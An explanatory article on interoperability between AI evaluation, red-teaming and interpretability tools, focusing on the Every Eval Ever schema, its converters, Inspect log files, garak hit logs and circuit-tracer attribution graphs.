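# Interoperability standards between AI evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability tools

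## What the three kinds of tool produce and what connecting them requires

Developers, auditors and researchers examine AI models with three kinds of software. An evaluation harness runs a model on a set of tasks, scores the answers and saves a log. A red-teaming tool searches for inputs that make a model or an application misbehave, and records those that succeed. An interpretability tool reads or changes a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Each tool records results in its own format, so someone usually has to convert a result from one tool before another can use it. Interoperability standards are meant to remove that work by setting shared rules for recording results.

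The three kinds of tool overlap. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that some resemble fixed benchmarks while others are general harnesses to which a red team adds its own tests. When connecting tools, the kind of tool matters less than the files it produces.

### What each tool leaves on disk

Inspect is an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes one log for every task it runs. The log uses JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values, or a compact binary version of the same structure. Its header gives the task, the model, the settings, whether the run succeeded, and the overall scores. A list of samples follows the header, one per test item, each with its input, the model's output, the target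 answer and the score. If the model works as an agent, calling tools over many steps, the sample also contains the transcript, an ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results.

An Inspect log holds data at two levels. An aggregate record gives the settings and overall scores of one evaluation run, and an instance-level record gives the prompt, output and score for one test item. The items cannot be recovered from the aggregate, so users need the instance-level records to recompute the aggregate, apply a different scoring rule or look up what went wrong on a particular item. CSET raises the same problem with red-teaming summaries, which compress the variation between individual responses and limit users' ability to check the numbers. Inspect logs with instance-level records can reach several gigabytes, and Inspect has an option to load only the header.

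NVIDIA's garak is a red-teaming tool that scans language models. It sends the model sets of prompts, called probes, and passes the replies to detectors, which classify each reply as a failure or not. garak's *Reading the results* describes a scan of GPT-2 in which a profanity probe drew 20 replies. One keyword detector, for insults that refer to animals, flagged none of them. Another, for insults about mental disability, flagged three of the same 20, which garak reported as a 15% failure rate.

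According to garak's *Reporting*, a scan produces three files: a report with every attempt and its outcome, a web page of summary scores, and a hit log with only the attempts that a detector flagged. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, which documents a program for importing hit logs, lists the fields of each line, including the goal of the attack, the prompt, the output, the score, the probe, the detector and the "generator", garak's word for the system under attack. Each line is only roughly a finding (a red-team record that a given input produced a given failure in a given system), because a keyword match can be a false alarm.

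Interpretability tools work with activations and features. An activation is a number or vector computed inside a model while it processes an input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that an interpretability method assigns a meaning to. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a feature labeled "cities" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

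The open-source library circuit-tracer, by Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, takes its features from transcoders, components that researchers train separately to stand in for parts of the model. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library takes a single prompt and computes the direct effect of each active feature and each input token on the other features and on the scores of possible next tokens. Users can save the resulting attribution graph as a raw binary file or as JSON. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such graphs, describes the JSON layout it accepts in *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. Each node needs a feature number, a layer, a position in the prompt, a type and a label. Each link between nodes can carry a weight, but the layout has no field for a pass or a fail.

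Some interpretability tools produce no file. TransformerLens, the library circuit-tracer uses by default, returns activations as named arrays in memory. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* describes arrays of several shapes, depending on which part of the model they come from. The user has to write code to save these arrays before another program can read them.

### Reading a record and understanding it

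A schema is a written rule for which fields a data record has, what type each has and which are required. Inspect can print the schema of its own logs, and Neuronpedia offers a page that checks a graph against its schema. Checks like these serve syntactic interoperability, which exists when a second tool can read the record. Semantic interoperability asks for more: the second tool has to give the fields the meaning that the first tool intended. (European public-sector usage differs a little. Interoperable Europe's *Semantic Interoperability* places both the format and the meaning under the word "semantic".)

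Purely syntactic failures are easy to notice. For example, Inspect logs sometimes contain NaN ("not a number") and Inf (infinity), which Python can read but web browsers' built-in JSON readers cannot. UK AISI recommends a different reader, which solves the problem.

Semantic failures are harder to notice because they produce no error message. The summary entry in garak's report has a field named `absolute_score`, which is a pass rate, next to scores under `hit_at_k`, which are hit rates. The GPT-2 result above is a pass rate of 0.85, or a hit rate of 0.15. Any JSON reader will load either number, but if a dashboard developer mistakes `absolute_score` for the rate of successful attacks, the dashboard will show a model that passed 85% of the time as one that failed 85% of the time.

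Neuronpedia's graphs contain a similar trap. When a graph relies on the site's own feature descriptions, the `feature` field must combine the layer number *L* and the feature's index *i* in one integer:

feature = (*L* + *i*)(*L* + *i* + 1)/2 + *i*

Feature 253 in layer 0 then becomes 32,384. If a tool wrote 253 instead, its output would still satisfy the schema, because 253 is an integer, but reversing the formula would give feature 0 in layer 22.

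### Why a common format is attractive

The tools' outputs vary widely. Yee (2025), who maintains the catalogue behind the CSET survey, lists each tool's outputs. Garak produces a query log, a hit log and a debug log. AgentDojo, a test bench for attacks on AI agents, writes a trace log and returns a Python object. Captum, an interpretability library, gives attributions over a model's components. For PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming framework, Yee entered "query log?" with the question mark. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 reporting formats for evaluation results alone. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which introduced the library of that name, describes the tools for circuit analysis as "spread across multiple libraries".

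One remedy is to write converters, which are programs that rewrite one tool's output in another format without changing the tool. Suppose ten tools produce results and eight tools could use them. Connecting every producer directly to every consumer takes 10 × 8 = 80 converters. With a common format, each producer needs one converter into it and each consumer needs one out of it, for a total of 10 + 8 = 18. Adding an eleventh producer takes eight more converters with direct connections, but only one with the common format.

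Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference work on connecting business applications, calculates that six applications that all send messages to one another need 30 translators if they are linked directly, but only 12 if they share a common data model. With three applications, both approaches need six translators, and with two, the common model needs four while direct links need two. A common model therefore reduces the number of translators only when more than three tools all exchange data.

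The saving depends on the common format being able to hold what every tool needs. If a consumer replays attacks and needs the whole conversation, but the common format has room only for the last prompt, both converters will run without error and the result will be useless. Someone then has to build a direct link for that pair. If 20 of the 80 pairs need one, the total is 38 converters rather than 18. Adding fields helps only if producers fill them in. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records, which lets in old results that a stricter rule would exclude, but a valid record may then lack a field that a particular consumer needs. The figure of 80 is also a high estimate, because it counts every pair, even those where the consumer has no use for the producer's data.

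A common format also need not be neutral, meaning free of control by the maker of any one tool that uses it. Several groups use Neuronpedia's graph schema, for example, but Neuronpedia, which runs one of the tools that read it, defines what a valid file looks like. Lin reports that Neuronpedia based the schema on Anthropic's original data formats, and that researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI have supplied graphs of other models.

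### How much of the tool has to change

Proposals for shared formats often promise to connect tools "without altering internals". The promise is practical because people who connect existing applications often cannot modify them, as Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Introduction to Message Transformation* observes. But the phrase can cover different amounts of change.

A converter reads files that a tool already writes, so the tool itself doesn't have to change. DefectDojo, software for tracking security vulnerabilities, has a converter for garak. A user uploads the hit log, and DefectDojo merges hits that share a probe, a target and a detector into one entry with a count. A converter has to infer anything the file doesn't contain. In this case, DefectDojo infers severity from the detector's score and the type of probe. A converter also depends on the file format staying the same, and DefectDojo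 tested this one against version 0.15 of garak's hit log. When UK AISI changed how Inspect stores repeated messages in order to save space, users of Inspect Scout, a companion program for analysing transcripts, needed a newer version of Scout to read the logs.

Exporters and instrumentation add code around the tool without changing its main logic. An exporter gives the tool another way to write out its results. For example, an older edition of garak's *Reporting* documents an option that restructures a finished report into the schema of the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of AI failures. Instrumentation captures data that would otherwise be lost while the tool or model is running. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the library places named points inside the network that pass values through unchanged, and a user can attach a function to any of them to copy the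 value "without modifying the model code". A function that returns a new value replaces the activation, so the same mechanism can also interfere with a run. Code that attaches these functions depends on the points' names, which differ between the library's older and current default systems. One attention value in layer 5 is `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` in the older system and `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` in the current one, where the old name works only in a compatibility mode.

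For a tool to use the common format natively, its maintainers must change the code that saves results so that it writes that format directly. This avoids the guesswork of conversion because the tool still has all its own information when it saves the results. But it also requires the maintainers' consent and continuing work, which the promise about internals was meant to avoid.

### A case that needs all three kinds of data

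Suppose a garak scan of Gemma-2-2B finds a prompt that leads the model to produce abusive text. The tester wants to know whether the failure recurs and whether it has an identifiable internal cause.

To check whether the failure recurs, the tester adds the prompt from the hit log and some reworded versions to an Inspect task and runs it many times. The Inspect scorer has to apply the same criterion as garak's detector, or a difference in the failure rate may come from the scorer. To look for a cause, the tester gives the same prompt to circuit-tracer and finds the features with the strongest effect on the first offending token. The resulting graph provides only a hypothesis. Circuit-tracer can also set features to chosen values, so the tester suppresses the suspected features to see whether the abuse stops, then suppresses unrelated ones as a control. If only the suspected features make a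 difference, that is fair evidence that they are a cause.

Each step needs data from the one before, and the three files line up only in part:

| What the next tool needs | Inspect log | garak hit log | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model | model name in `eval` | `generator` | `scan` |
| What went in | `input` | `prompt` | `prompt`, `prompt_tokens` |
| What came out | `output` | `output` | possible next tokens only |
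| Judgement | `score`, with `target` | `score`, with `detector` | none |
| Place inside the model | none | none | `layer`, `ctx_idx`, `feature` |

Even the data in the top row must be matched carefully. Inspect identifies a model by provider and model name, garak's sample scan lists `gpt2` with a separate loader, and Neuronpedia requires its own identifier, such as `gemma-2-2b`. A program needs an agreed list of names to recognize that three files concern the same model. Prompts are also hard to match, because garak stores them as nested conversations while circuit-tracer takes a plain string, and different ways of flattening a conversation can give the model different tokens. The last step works for relatively few models, because circuit-tracer needs the model's weights and ready-made transcoders, which its PyPI page lists for open models of up to 27 billion parameters. For a commercial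 model behind a hosted service, an outside tester can usually connect only the red-teaming and evaluation data.

There are three positions on how to connect these tools. Some people favour a translation layer such as Every Eval Ever, which converts what tools already produce into a shared schema. Others would adopt a format that a widely used tool already writes, with Inspect's logs as the obvious candidate. Commercial vendors argue for sharing only some of their results. The three groups disagree about whether a converted score keeps its meaning, whether testers can exchange red-team findings, whether interpretability results fit a shared record, and who should own and maintain a standard.

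## The case for a translation layer above existing tools

Supporters of a translation layer argue that it can make use of existing results. Evaluators have published hundreds of thousands of scores in papers, on leaderboards and in harness logs. A converter can translate these now, without the consent of the harnesses' maintainers, while a better log format would only help with future results. Batzner and colleagues therefore present Every Eval Ever as a layer above the harnesses rather than another harness.

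A second reason is the cost of rerunning evaluations. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 model-benchmark pairs in their database, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark, would cost about $4,000 with a very cheap model, $221,000 with a mid-priced model and a second model to grade the answers, and $368,000 with an expensive one. They consider the lowest figure unrealistic, and none of the three includes agents or reasoning models, which cost far more to run. The estimate is rough, but few researchers could pay even the middle figure to reproduce existing results.

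A shared record can also keep a score together with its context. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with Stanford University's HELM harness, and 48.8 with EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness. In a table of scores alone, one of these published results would look like a mistake. Every Eval Ever keeps both as valid records and names the harness used for each.

### Origins in a workshop and a dataset format

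The project began at Evaluating Evaluations, a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026, and the paper followed in June. EleutherAI's *EvalEval Coallition* describes the coalition as a partnership with the University of Edinburgh and Hugging Face, whose website, the Hub, hosts most openly available models.

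Every Eval Ever describes an evaluation run in one structured record, as Croissant does for a machine-learning dataset. Both the format and its open design process were modeled on Croissant's. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on Every Eval Ever, and about 110 commented less formally.

A proposed field could enter the schema only if at least one existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other evaluators to be able to report it in future. These criteria suit a translation layer, because a converter can only carry over what tools record. The first criterion also excludes any setting that nobody records yet, however useful it would be.

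### What a record contains

Each record is a JSON file about one run of one model. The source block shows who produced the result and how it reached the database. Its `source_type` is `evaluation_run` for a local run and `documentation` for a number that someone copied from a paper or leaderboard. The `evaluator_relationship` field indicates whether the model's developer or an outsider ran the test.

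The model block records the model's name, in the form developer/model, and how the evaluator ran it. `inference_platform` names a remote service, such as OpenAI's, and `inference_engine` names software on the evaluator's own machines. The same weights can produce different answers on different services or on two versions of one engine, so these fields can explain why two scores for the same model differ.

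Each result has a `metric_config` object that records the score's direction, type and range. This information is needed because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test that measures the share of problems solved. If a converter set `lower_is_better` to false for garak's pass rate, the misreading described in section 1 would be much less likely. Each result can also include its own generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Contributors leave out settings they do not know, and the schema does not fill in defaults.

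The record below is a hypothetical example in which the tester from section 1 reran the garak prompt and its variants 200 times in Inspect, and Gemma-2-2B produced abusive text 24 times. It leaves out most optional fields, and the project's validator might require more detail inside some blocks.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "abuse_rerun/gemma-2-2b/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
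  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.200" },
  "model_info": {
    "id": "google/gemma-2-2b",
    "developer": "google",
    "inference_engine": { "name": "vllm", "version": "0.6.0" }
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_result_id": "abuse_rate",
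      "evaluation_name": "abuse_rerun",
      "source_data": { "source_type": "other" },
      "metric_config": {
        "metric_id": "abuse_rate",
        "lower_is_better": true,
        "score_type": "continuous"
      },
      "score_details": { "score": 0.12 },
      "generation_config": {
        "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 256 }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The 200 individual replies would go into an optional companion file with one line per test item. Each line repeats the `evaluation_id` and can specify which result the item contributed to. An item that counts towards two metrics gets two lines.

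Every line also has an interaction type, a field that programs can check to find where the model's response is stored. A `single_turn` item, such as an exam question, must have an `output` object and may not have a list of messages. `multi_turn` items, such as conversations, and `agentic` items, whose messages can also contain tool calls, must have the list and may not have the `output` object.

Lines can include a hash, a short code computed from the prompt and the reference answer. Two tools that number the same benchmark differently will still produce the same hash for the same question, so an analyst can match their results. Any difference in the text, even an extra space in one tool's prompt, would change the hash and prevent a match.

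### Following one Inspect log through the converter

The project maintains converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. The Inspect converter reads the log with Inspect's own library, then builds the record piece by piece because few fields correspond one to one.

The converter first records details of the run as a whole. It takes the time from the log's statistics or, if they lack a start time, from the log's creation date. It takes the harness version from the list of installed packages. For the model, it starts with the name the user typed and refines it with the name the service returned with its answers. Batzner and colleagues give the example of `openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini`, which can become `openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. Unlike the name in the log's header, the new name identifies the dated version.

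In another example, the converter rewrites `ollama/qwen2.5:0.5b` as `ollama/qwen2.5-0.5b`. The schema expects the developer's name before the slash, but Ollama is a program for running models locally, and Alibaba developed Qwen. A search for Alibaba's models by developer would miss this record unless another step corrected the name.

The converter next guesses the dataset's source from the form of its location. If the location has the form namespace/name, the converter treats it as a dataset on Hugging Face. Otherwise, it keeps Inspect's original description as extra detail. The guess can be wrong, because a local folder called `data/prompts` has the same form.

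The converter then turns each metric from the Inspect scorer into one result, except the standard error, which it attaches to a score as a measure of uncertainty. If a second model graded the answers, the converter can also keep that model's name and grading instructions. It puts the temperature and similar values in the settings block, along with the tools available to the model, the limits on the run and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which an agent's code runs).

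Inspect does not label individual samples as single-turn, multi-turn or agentic, so the converter infers the type from the messages. It records a sample as `agentic` if any message came from a tool, as `multi_turn` if there are several replies from the model and no tool messages, and as `single_turn` otherwise. A sample in which an agent had a web browser and a code interpreter but answered straight away therefore counts as `single_turn`. One agent benchmark can produce a file of mixed types, and a researcher who keeps only the `agentic` lines would drop the cases where the agent did not use its tools.

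The converter makes its riskiest inference when a score is missing. It first looks for the final value that Inspect computed for the sample, then for intermediate values, then for the raw score. If it finds none, it compares the model's output with the reference answer and derives a score from the match. This is reasonable for an arithmetic question, but an essay that a judge model should have graded will almost never match the reference, so the record can show a failure where the log showed no result. The lm-eval-harness converter simply writes a score of 0.0 and "incorrect" when it finds no number. Batzner and colleagues do not mention a flag that would distinguish such scores from those the harness assigned.

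HELM poses a different problem because it spreads a run over several files. The converter needs four of them: `run_spec.json` for the settings, `scenario_state.json` for the prompts and answers, `scenario.json` for the name of the benchmark, and `per_instance_stats.json` for the score of each item. A fifth file, `stats.json`, has the overall scores. It is optional, but without it the aggregate part of the record may be empty even though every item has a score. HELM also has no single start time, so the converter uses the earliest time at which the harness sent a prompt.

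After conversion, a validator checks that required fields are present, that values have the right type and that the parts of the record are consistent with each other. A user can run it locally before submitting, and a bot checks submissions to the shared database. Neither check can detect that `ollama` is not a developer or that a 0.0 stands for a missing grade, because both are well-formed values.

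The argument for leaving tools alone still holds even though the converter has to guess. Someone who connected Inspect directly to a leaderboard would have to make the same guesses, probably without writing them down. A shared converter at least keeps them in one place, where others can check and correct them.

### Three design choices and their costs

The first choice, to accept partial records, still leaves a few required fields, which cause problems. Every record must name the evaluation library, for example, but many contributors ran their own scripts and had no library to name. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, which collects comments on version 0.2.2 up to July 2026, notes that these contributors filled the field with "a lot of different things". The maintainers want to show contributors a fallback of "unknown", but have not decided whether it suits every kind of field, since a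 numeric field, for instance, would have to become text to hold it.

Each run's file also gets a UUID, a random identifier so long that two files should never share one. The designers decided against identifying runs by their content, such as the model, benchmark and temperature, because no fixed list of settings is sure to tell two runs apart. With UUIDs, repeated and conflicting runs all stay visible, including the two LLaMA scores, but everyone who analyses the data has to decide which records are duplicates. The readable `evaluation_id` doesn't reliably reveal duplicates, because it normally ends with the record's creation time. If two people convert the same log on different days, the database will hold two identifiers for one run.

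The third choice was to close the top level of the record, so that a file with an unlisted field there fails validation. This catches errors that an open schema would miss. If a contributor misspelled the optional field `evaluation_timestamp`, an open schema would accept the file, and the date would be missing from searches. Several blocks contain a slot called `additional_details` where adopters can put their own information. New versions of the schema can add official fields without changing old records.

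### What the closed schema meant for Drupal

Drupal is an open-source system for building websites, and its developers have several separate projects for testing AI features. A Drupal proposal would connect four of these projects in five layers, from test cases at the bottom to domain-specific extensions at the top. The second layer, the "result envelope", is a common wrapper for scores, and the proposal uses Every Eval Ever for it.

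Drupal's reasons match the general case for translation. Existing test modules would keep working as they do now, and each would get an adapter, or converter, when its maintainers were ready. There was also no obvious native format for everyone to adopt. Drupal considers OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, the closest candidate, but notes that popular agent frameworks diverge from it and from one another.

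Drupal's developers first planned to put their own metadata in a top-level field called `x_drupal`. They dropped the plan because the closed schema would have rejected every file, as Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking (every_eval_ever 0.2.2 + additional_details)* explains. They now put this data in the `additional_details` slots, and a proof of concept by Angie Byron, one of the developers, showed that this works end to end. Drupal needed no schema of its own for results, and its files remain valid for every other user of the format.

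Passing schema validation does not ensure that another program will interpret a file's scores correctly. Drupal wants its envelope to record which version of a scoring rubric produced a score because, as Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* explains, scores from before and after a major version change, say from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0, are not comparable. The shared schema has no dedicated field for a rubric version, so a Drupal adapter would have to put it in `additional_details`. An outside program could read the file without error, fail to recognise the key and average scores from both versions. The schema's closed top level protects the shared fields, but every adopter can still invent its own names inside `additional_details`.

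Drupal handles extensions to its test cases and rubrics differently. A module can add a new kind of check together with its definition, and a rubric that uses the check is valid on any site with the module installed. On other sites, the validator rejects the check as a typing error. Extensions then have a defined meaning, but the same file can be valid on one site and invalid on another, which would not work for a public database with contributors from everywhere.

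Adoption is also at an early stage. Drupal's tracking page lists a request for the first adapter, filed on 20 May 2026, and marks the second as still to be arranged. A third module already produces OpenTelemetry data but uses its own labels (`provider` instead of the conventional `gen_ai.system`), so its data needs translation even though it is in a common format.

### The size of the database

By 4 May 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Later sources show little change. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives about 229,000 results, and an undated IBM Research article gives about 230,000. The schema also seems unchanged, since the maintainers were still collecting comments on version 0.2.2 in July, with 79 open and none resolved.

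The number of models is probably too high, because it counts names rather than distinct models. Batzner and colleagues' list of the 25 most-evaluated models has separate rows for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Merged, they would pass GPT-4 to rank second. The list also counts "Human", with 545 runs, as a model.

About 71% of the runs reached the database through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, rather than from harness logs. Another 12% came through Hugging Face, and 2% from the Stanford centre that runs HELM. The database is therefore good evidence that a shared schema can hold published scores from very different sources, which changing the tools could not have achieved. It is weaker evidence that the schema connects tools to one another, because a score from a paper usually comes without the prompts and outputs that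 another tool would need.

### Programs that read the records

A common format is only worth the effort if software reads it. The most developed software that does so is Evaluation Cards, a website from the same coalition that shows each score with its background. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site combines Every Eval Ever records with separate descriptions of benchmarks and models. The site then marks whether a result has the settings needed to reproduce it, how complete its documentation is, who reported it, and whether it can be compared with others.

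Before any of that, the site has to standardize model names. One model may appear as `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-0613` or `OpenAI GPT-4`, and without a table of equivalents its results would be split across three entries. The site also places every score in a hierarchy. For example, the claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

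With names and levels sorted out, Reuel and colleagues could survey about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, scores came from only one organisation. Counted by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. These gaps would have been hard to measure while the results were in separate formats.

The cleaning also shows how much work the schema leaves to users of the data. For example, it has no marker for a score that averages other scores. One commenter in the EvalEval Coalition's review pointed out that "Mean win rate", a summary across HELM's benchmarks, looks like a result on a single benchmark, and that they have to guess which is which in their own software. If every user must build their own table of names and method for spotting averages, part of the saving in converters calculated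 in section 1 disappears, unless they all rely on a second shared layer such as Evaluation Cards.

The other main outlet is Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched in the same month as Every Eval Ever. Anyone can propose a score for a model on the Hub by submitting a small file to the model's page. The file needs only a benchmark, a task and a value. The model's page then displays the score with a badge showing its origin, and the benchmark's page adds it to a leaderboard. Model owners can reject submissions or hide results on their pages.

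Another converter turns Every Eval Ever records into these files. It copies the dataset, task, score and date, and adds a link to the full record, which has the settings these files lack. Before submitting, it compares each score with what the model's page already shows or has pending. It skips matching scores, flags conflicting ones, and submits nothing until the user has reviewed the list and typed a confirmation. According to the EvalEval Coalition, it handles four benchmarks so far (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K). It also skips models that have no page on the Hub, which excludes many of the commercial models that dominate the database, including GPT-4o, the model with the most runs.

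### What the shared data has made possible

Batzner and colleagues offer four studies as proof that shared records enable new research. Two of them, on perplexity scores and on reproducing HELM results, concern the meaning of converted scores. A third compares agents by cost as well as accuracy. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work in steps, and the study holds the model fixed while the scaffold changes:

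| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | $111 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | $166 |
| CocoaBench | GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | $342 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 77.8% | $87 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Code | 42.2% | $332 |
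| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51.1% | $412 |

On CocoaBench, the most expensive scaffold was also the least accurate. On CORE-Bench Hard, switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised accuracy by 36 percentage points with one version of Claude Opus and lowered it by 9 with another. A buyer who saw only one accuracy figure would miss both facts.

Batzner and colleagues write that none of the four studies was feasible without a unified format. That seems too strong for this study, because every comparison in the table is within one benchmark, and the CocoaBench figures come from a spreadsheet that the benchmark's makers had already published. An analyst could have drawn the same conclusions from the original files, though the shared format made the work quicker and put the two benchmarks side by side.

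The fourth study makes fuller use of the schema, because it needs the instance-level files. It applies item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker. The probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i))

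When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The study fitted this formula to three benchmarks, the largest with 350 items and 55 models, and found that the items in Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, were generally harder than those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This method requires each model's result on each item, so overall scores aren't enough. The comparison between benchmarks calls for some caution because the study fitted each one separately and with a different number of models. An item may therefore seem hard partly because the models tested on it were weaker.

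### Limits on coverage

The schema works best for text-based tests of a single model, as Batzner and colleagues acknowledge. It only partly supports evaluations with images or sound, tests where people vote for the better of two answers, and settings where several agents interact. Each record has one model block, so a system that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model does not fit naturally. The maintainers intend to address this with a more modular version. OpenEval, a separate repository with its own schema, already serves users who prefer records organised around test items, but moving data between the two would require another converter.

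Coverage also depends on what people choose to submit. Leaderboard operators and AI companies can leave out settings, and the schema can only show that they are missing. Logs never record some facts about a run, such as the exact configuration of the service behind a model, so no converter can recover them. The converters that Batzner and colleagues list read data from evaluation harnesses and leaderboards, but none reads a garak hit log or an attribution graph.

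## The case for adopting formats that tools already write

The alternative to a translation layer is to adopt a format that some tool already writes. Other programs that read this format directly avoid the guesswork of conversion, because the tool records the facts of a run while it still has them.

Some facts, such as the identifier a provider returns for each request to a hosted model, are available only during a run and can't be reconstructed from a table of scores. According to UK AISI, Inspect logs these identifiers, including those of retries, for several large providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A tester who gets a strange answer can then ask the provider about that exact request.

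Existing formats also have software that supports them. Several programs for viewing and analysing transcripts can already open Inspect logs, whereas a new schema starts with no software that can read it.

Adopting native formats doesn't help with results whose logs nobody kept or published, such as many of the scores that Every Eval Ever took from papers. The argument for it therefore applies to future evaluations. It is strongest for agents, because their runs can go wrong in ways that a single score doesn't reveal.

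There are three main candidates. Inspect's log format belongs to a single harness. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) covers only agent transcripts, but several tools support it. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions cover any software that calls a generative model, including products in everyday use.

### Inspect's log as the common format

An Inspect log has the following main fields:

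| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version` | version of the file format, currently 2 |
| `status` | whether the run started, succeeded, failed or was cancelled |
| `eval` | task, model and creation time |
| `plan` | the steps used to produce answers, and the model's settings |
| `results` | overall scores |
| `stats` | tokens used |
| `error` | details of the error, if the run failed |
| `samples` | one entry per test item |
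| `reductions` | combined scores for items that the model attempted several times |
| `log_updates` | later changes to tags and metadata, with author and reason |

The `status` and `error` fields let a reader tell a crashed run from a completed run with poor scores. UK AISI advises users to check the status before analysing anything else.

Users can also correct a log without erasing its history. Suppose the scorer in the rerun of the garak prompt marked one reply as abusive because the model quoted an insult in order to reject it. The tester can change that score and record a name and a reason for the change. Inspect keeps the old value in the score's history and recalculates the overall rate, which falls from 24 in 200 (0.12) to 23 in 200 (0.115).

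A lab can't always recompute another lab's scores from the log. If a test's author defined a custom metric in the task's code, the log contains the metric's name but not the code. A lab without that code can still read the score, but Inspect will stop with an error if the lab tries to recompute it.

A log can also be used to rerun an evaluation. One Inspect command extracts the task, model, settings and other configuration from the log into a file, and another command runs the evaluation again from that file.

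This makes logs from strangers risky in a way that a table of scores is not, because whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, including the location of the task's code. Inspect doesn't load that code when a user views or edits a log, unless the user declares the log trusted. Retrying or rescoring an evaluation does run code specified in the log, so UK AISI recommends doing either only with trusted logs.

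Agents make logs large. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with each call, so a log that saves every call in full repeats the early messages many times. If each of *n* calls adds one message, the log holds

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

messages. After 100 calls, it has 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are different. Inspect version 0.3.206 introduced a way to store repeated messages once and a stronger compression method. UK AISI reports that together they reduce files for typical agent benchmarks to about a tenth of their size, and files for longer tasks by much more.

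Even a log written during the run omits some data. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A tester who suspects that Inspect changed a prompt on its way to the model may need to turn on full logging and repeat the run.

### How Inspect Scout and Docent use the format

Inspect Scout, a program for analysing transcripts, can read Inspect logs directly. It can also collect transcripts from many sources in one database. Meridian Labs' *Transcripts Database* describes this database as "a common baseline format" for Scout's scanners, which search the transcripts. The database requires only an identifier and a list of messages for each transcript. Users can add other columns, such as the task name, and filter by them.

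Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts* documents ready-made importers for LangSmith and Logfire, two services for monitoring AI applications. The LangSmith importer accepts records of agents built with LangChain, a popular framework, and of direct calls to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Logfire importer accepts records of agents built with Pydantic AI and of calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

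For any other source, the user writes a function that converts each file into a Scout transcript. Inspect has helper functions for messages in OpenAI's format, so the user often only has to specify where the identifier, messages and metadata are in the file.

Scout inserts a transcript with a given identifier only once, so users can safely resume an interrupted import. But if a tester corrects a score in an Inspect log after importing it, a second import will presumably skip the transcript and leave the old score in the database.

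Docent, a program from the research organisation Transluce for examining agent runs, also accepts Inspect logs. Users can upload a log on Docent's website or load it with their own code. Transluce's *Ingest via SDK* states that Docent's message schema is compatible with Inspect's as of version 0.3.93, so users don't have to map messages field by field. By contrast, the code in Transluce's example for τ-bench, a benchmark that includes airline customer service, has to rebuild every tool call from its parts.

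Transluce's sample code for Inspect logs copies the messages, scores and metadata but leaves out the list of events, where Inspect keeps details such as request identifiers. The code uses a scorer called `includes` to fill in whether the answer was correct. With any other scorer, that entry stays empty, although a separate field still holds the full scores.

The sample code also leaves out the reference answer, unless the task's author put it in the sample's metadata. Transluce recommends that users who want Docent to find mistakes in the answer key provide it with the exact answer. Someone who copied the sample code unchanged could therefore have readable transcripts but be unable to find those mistakes.

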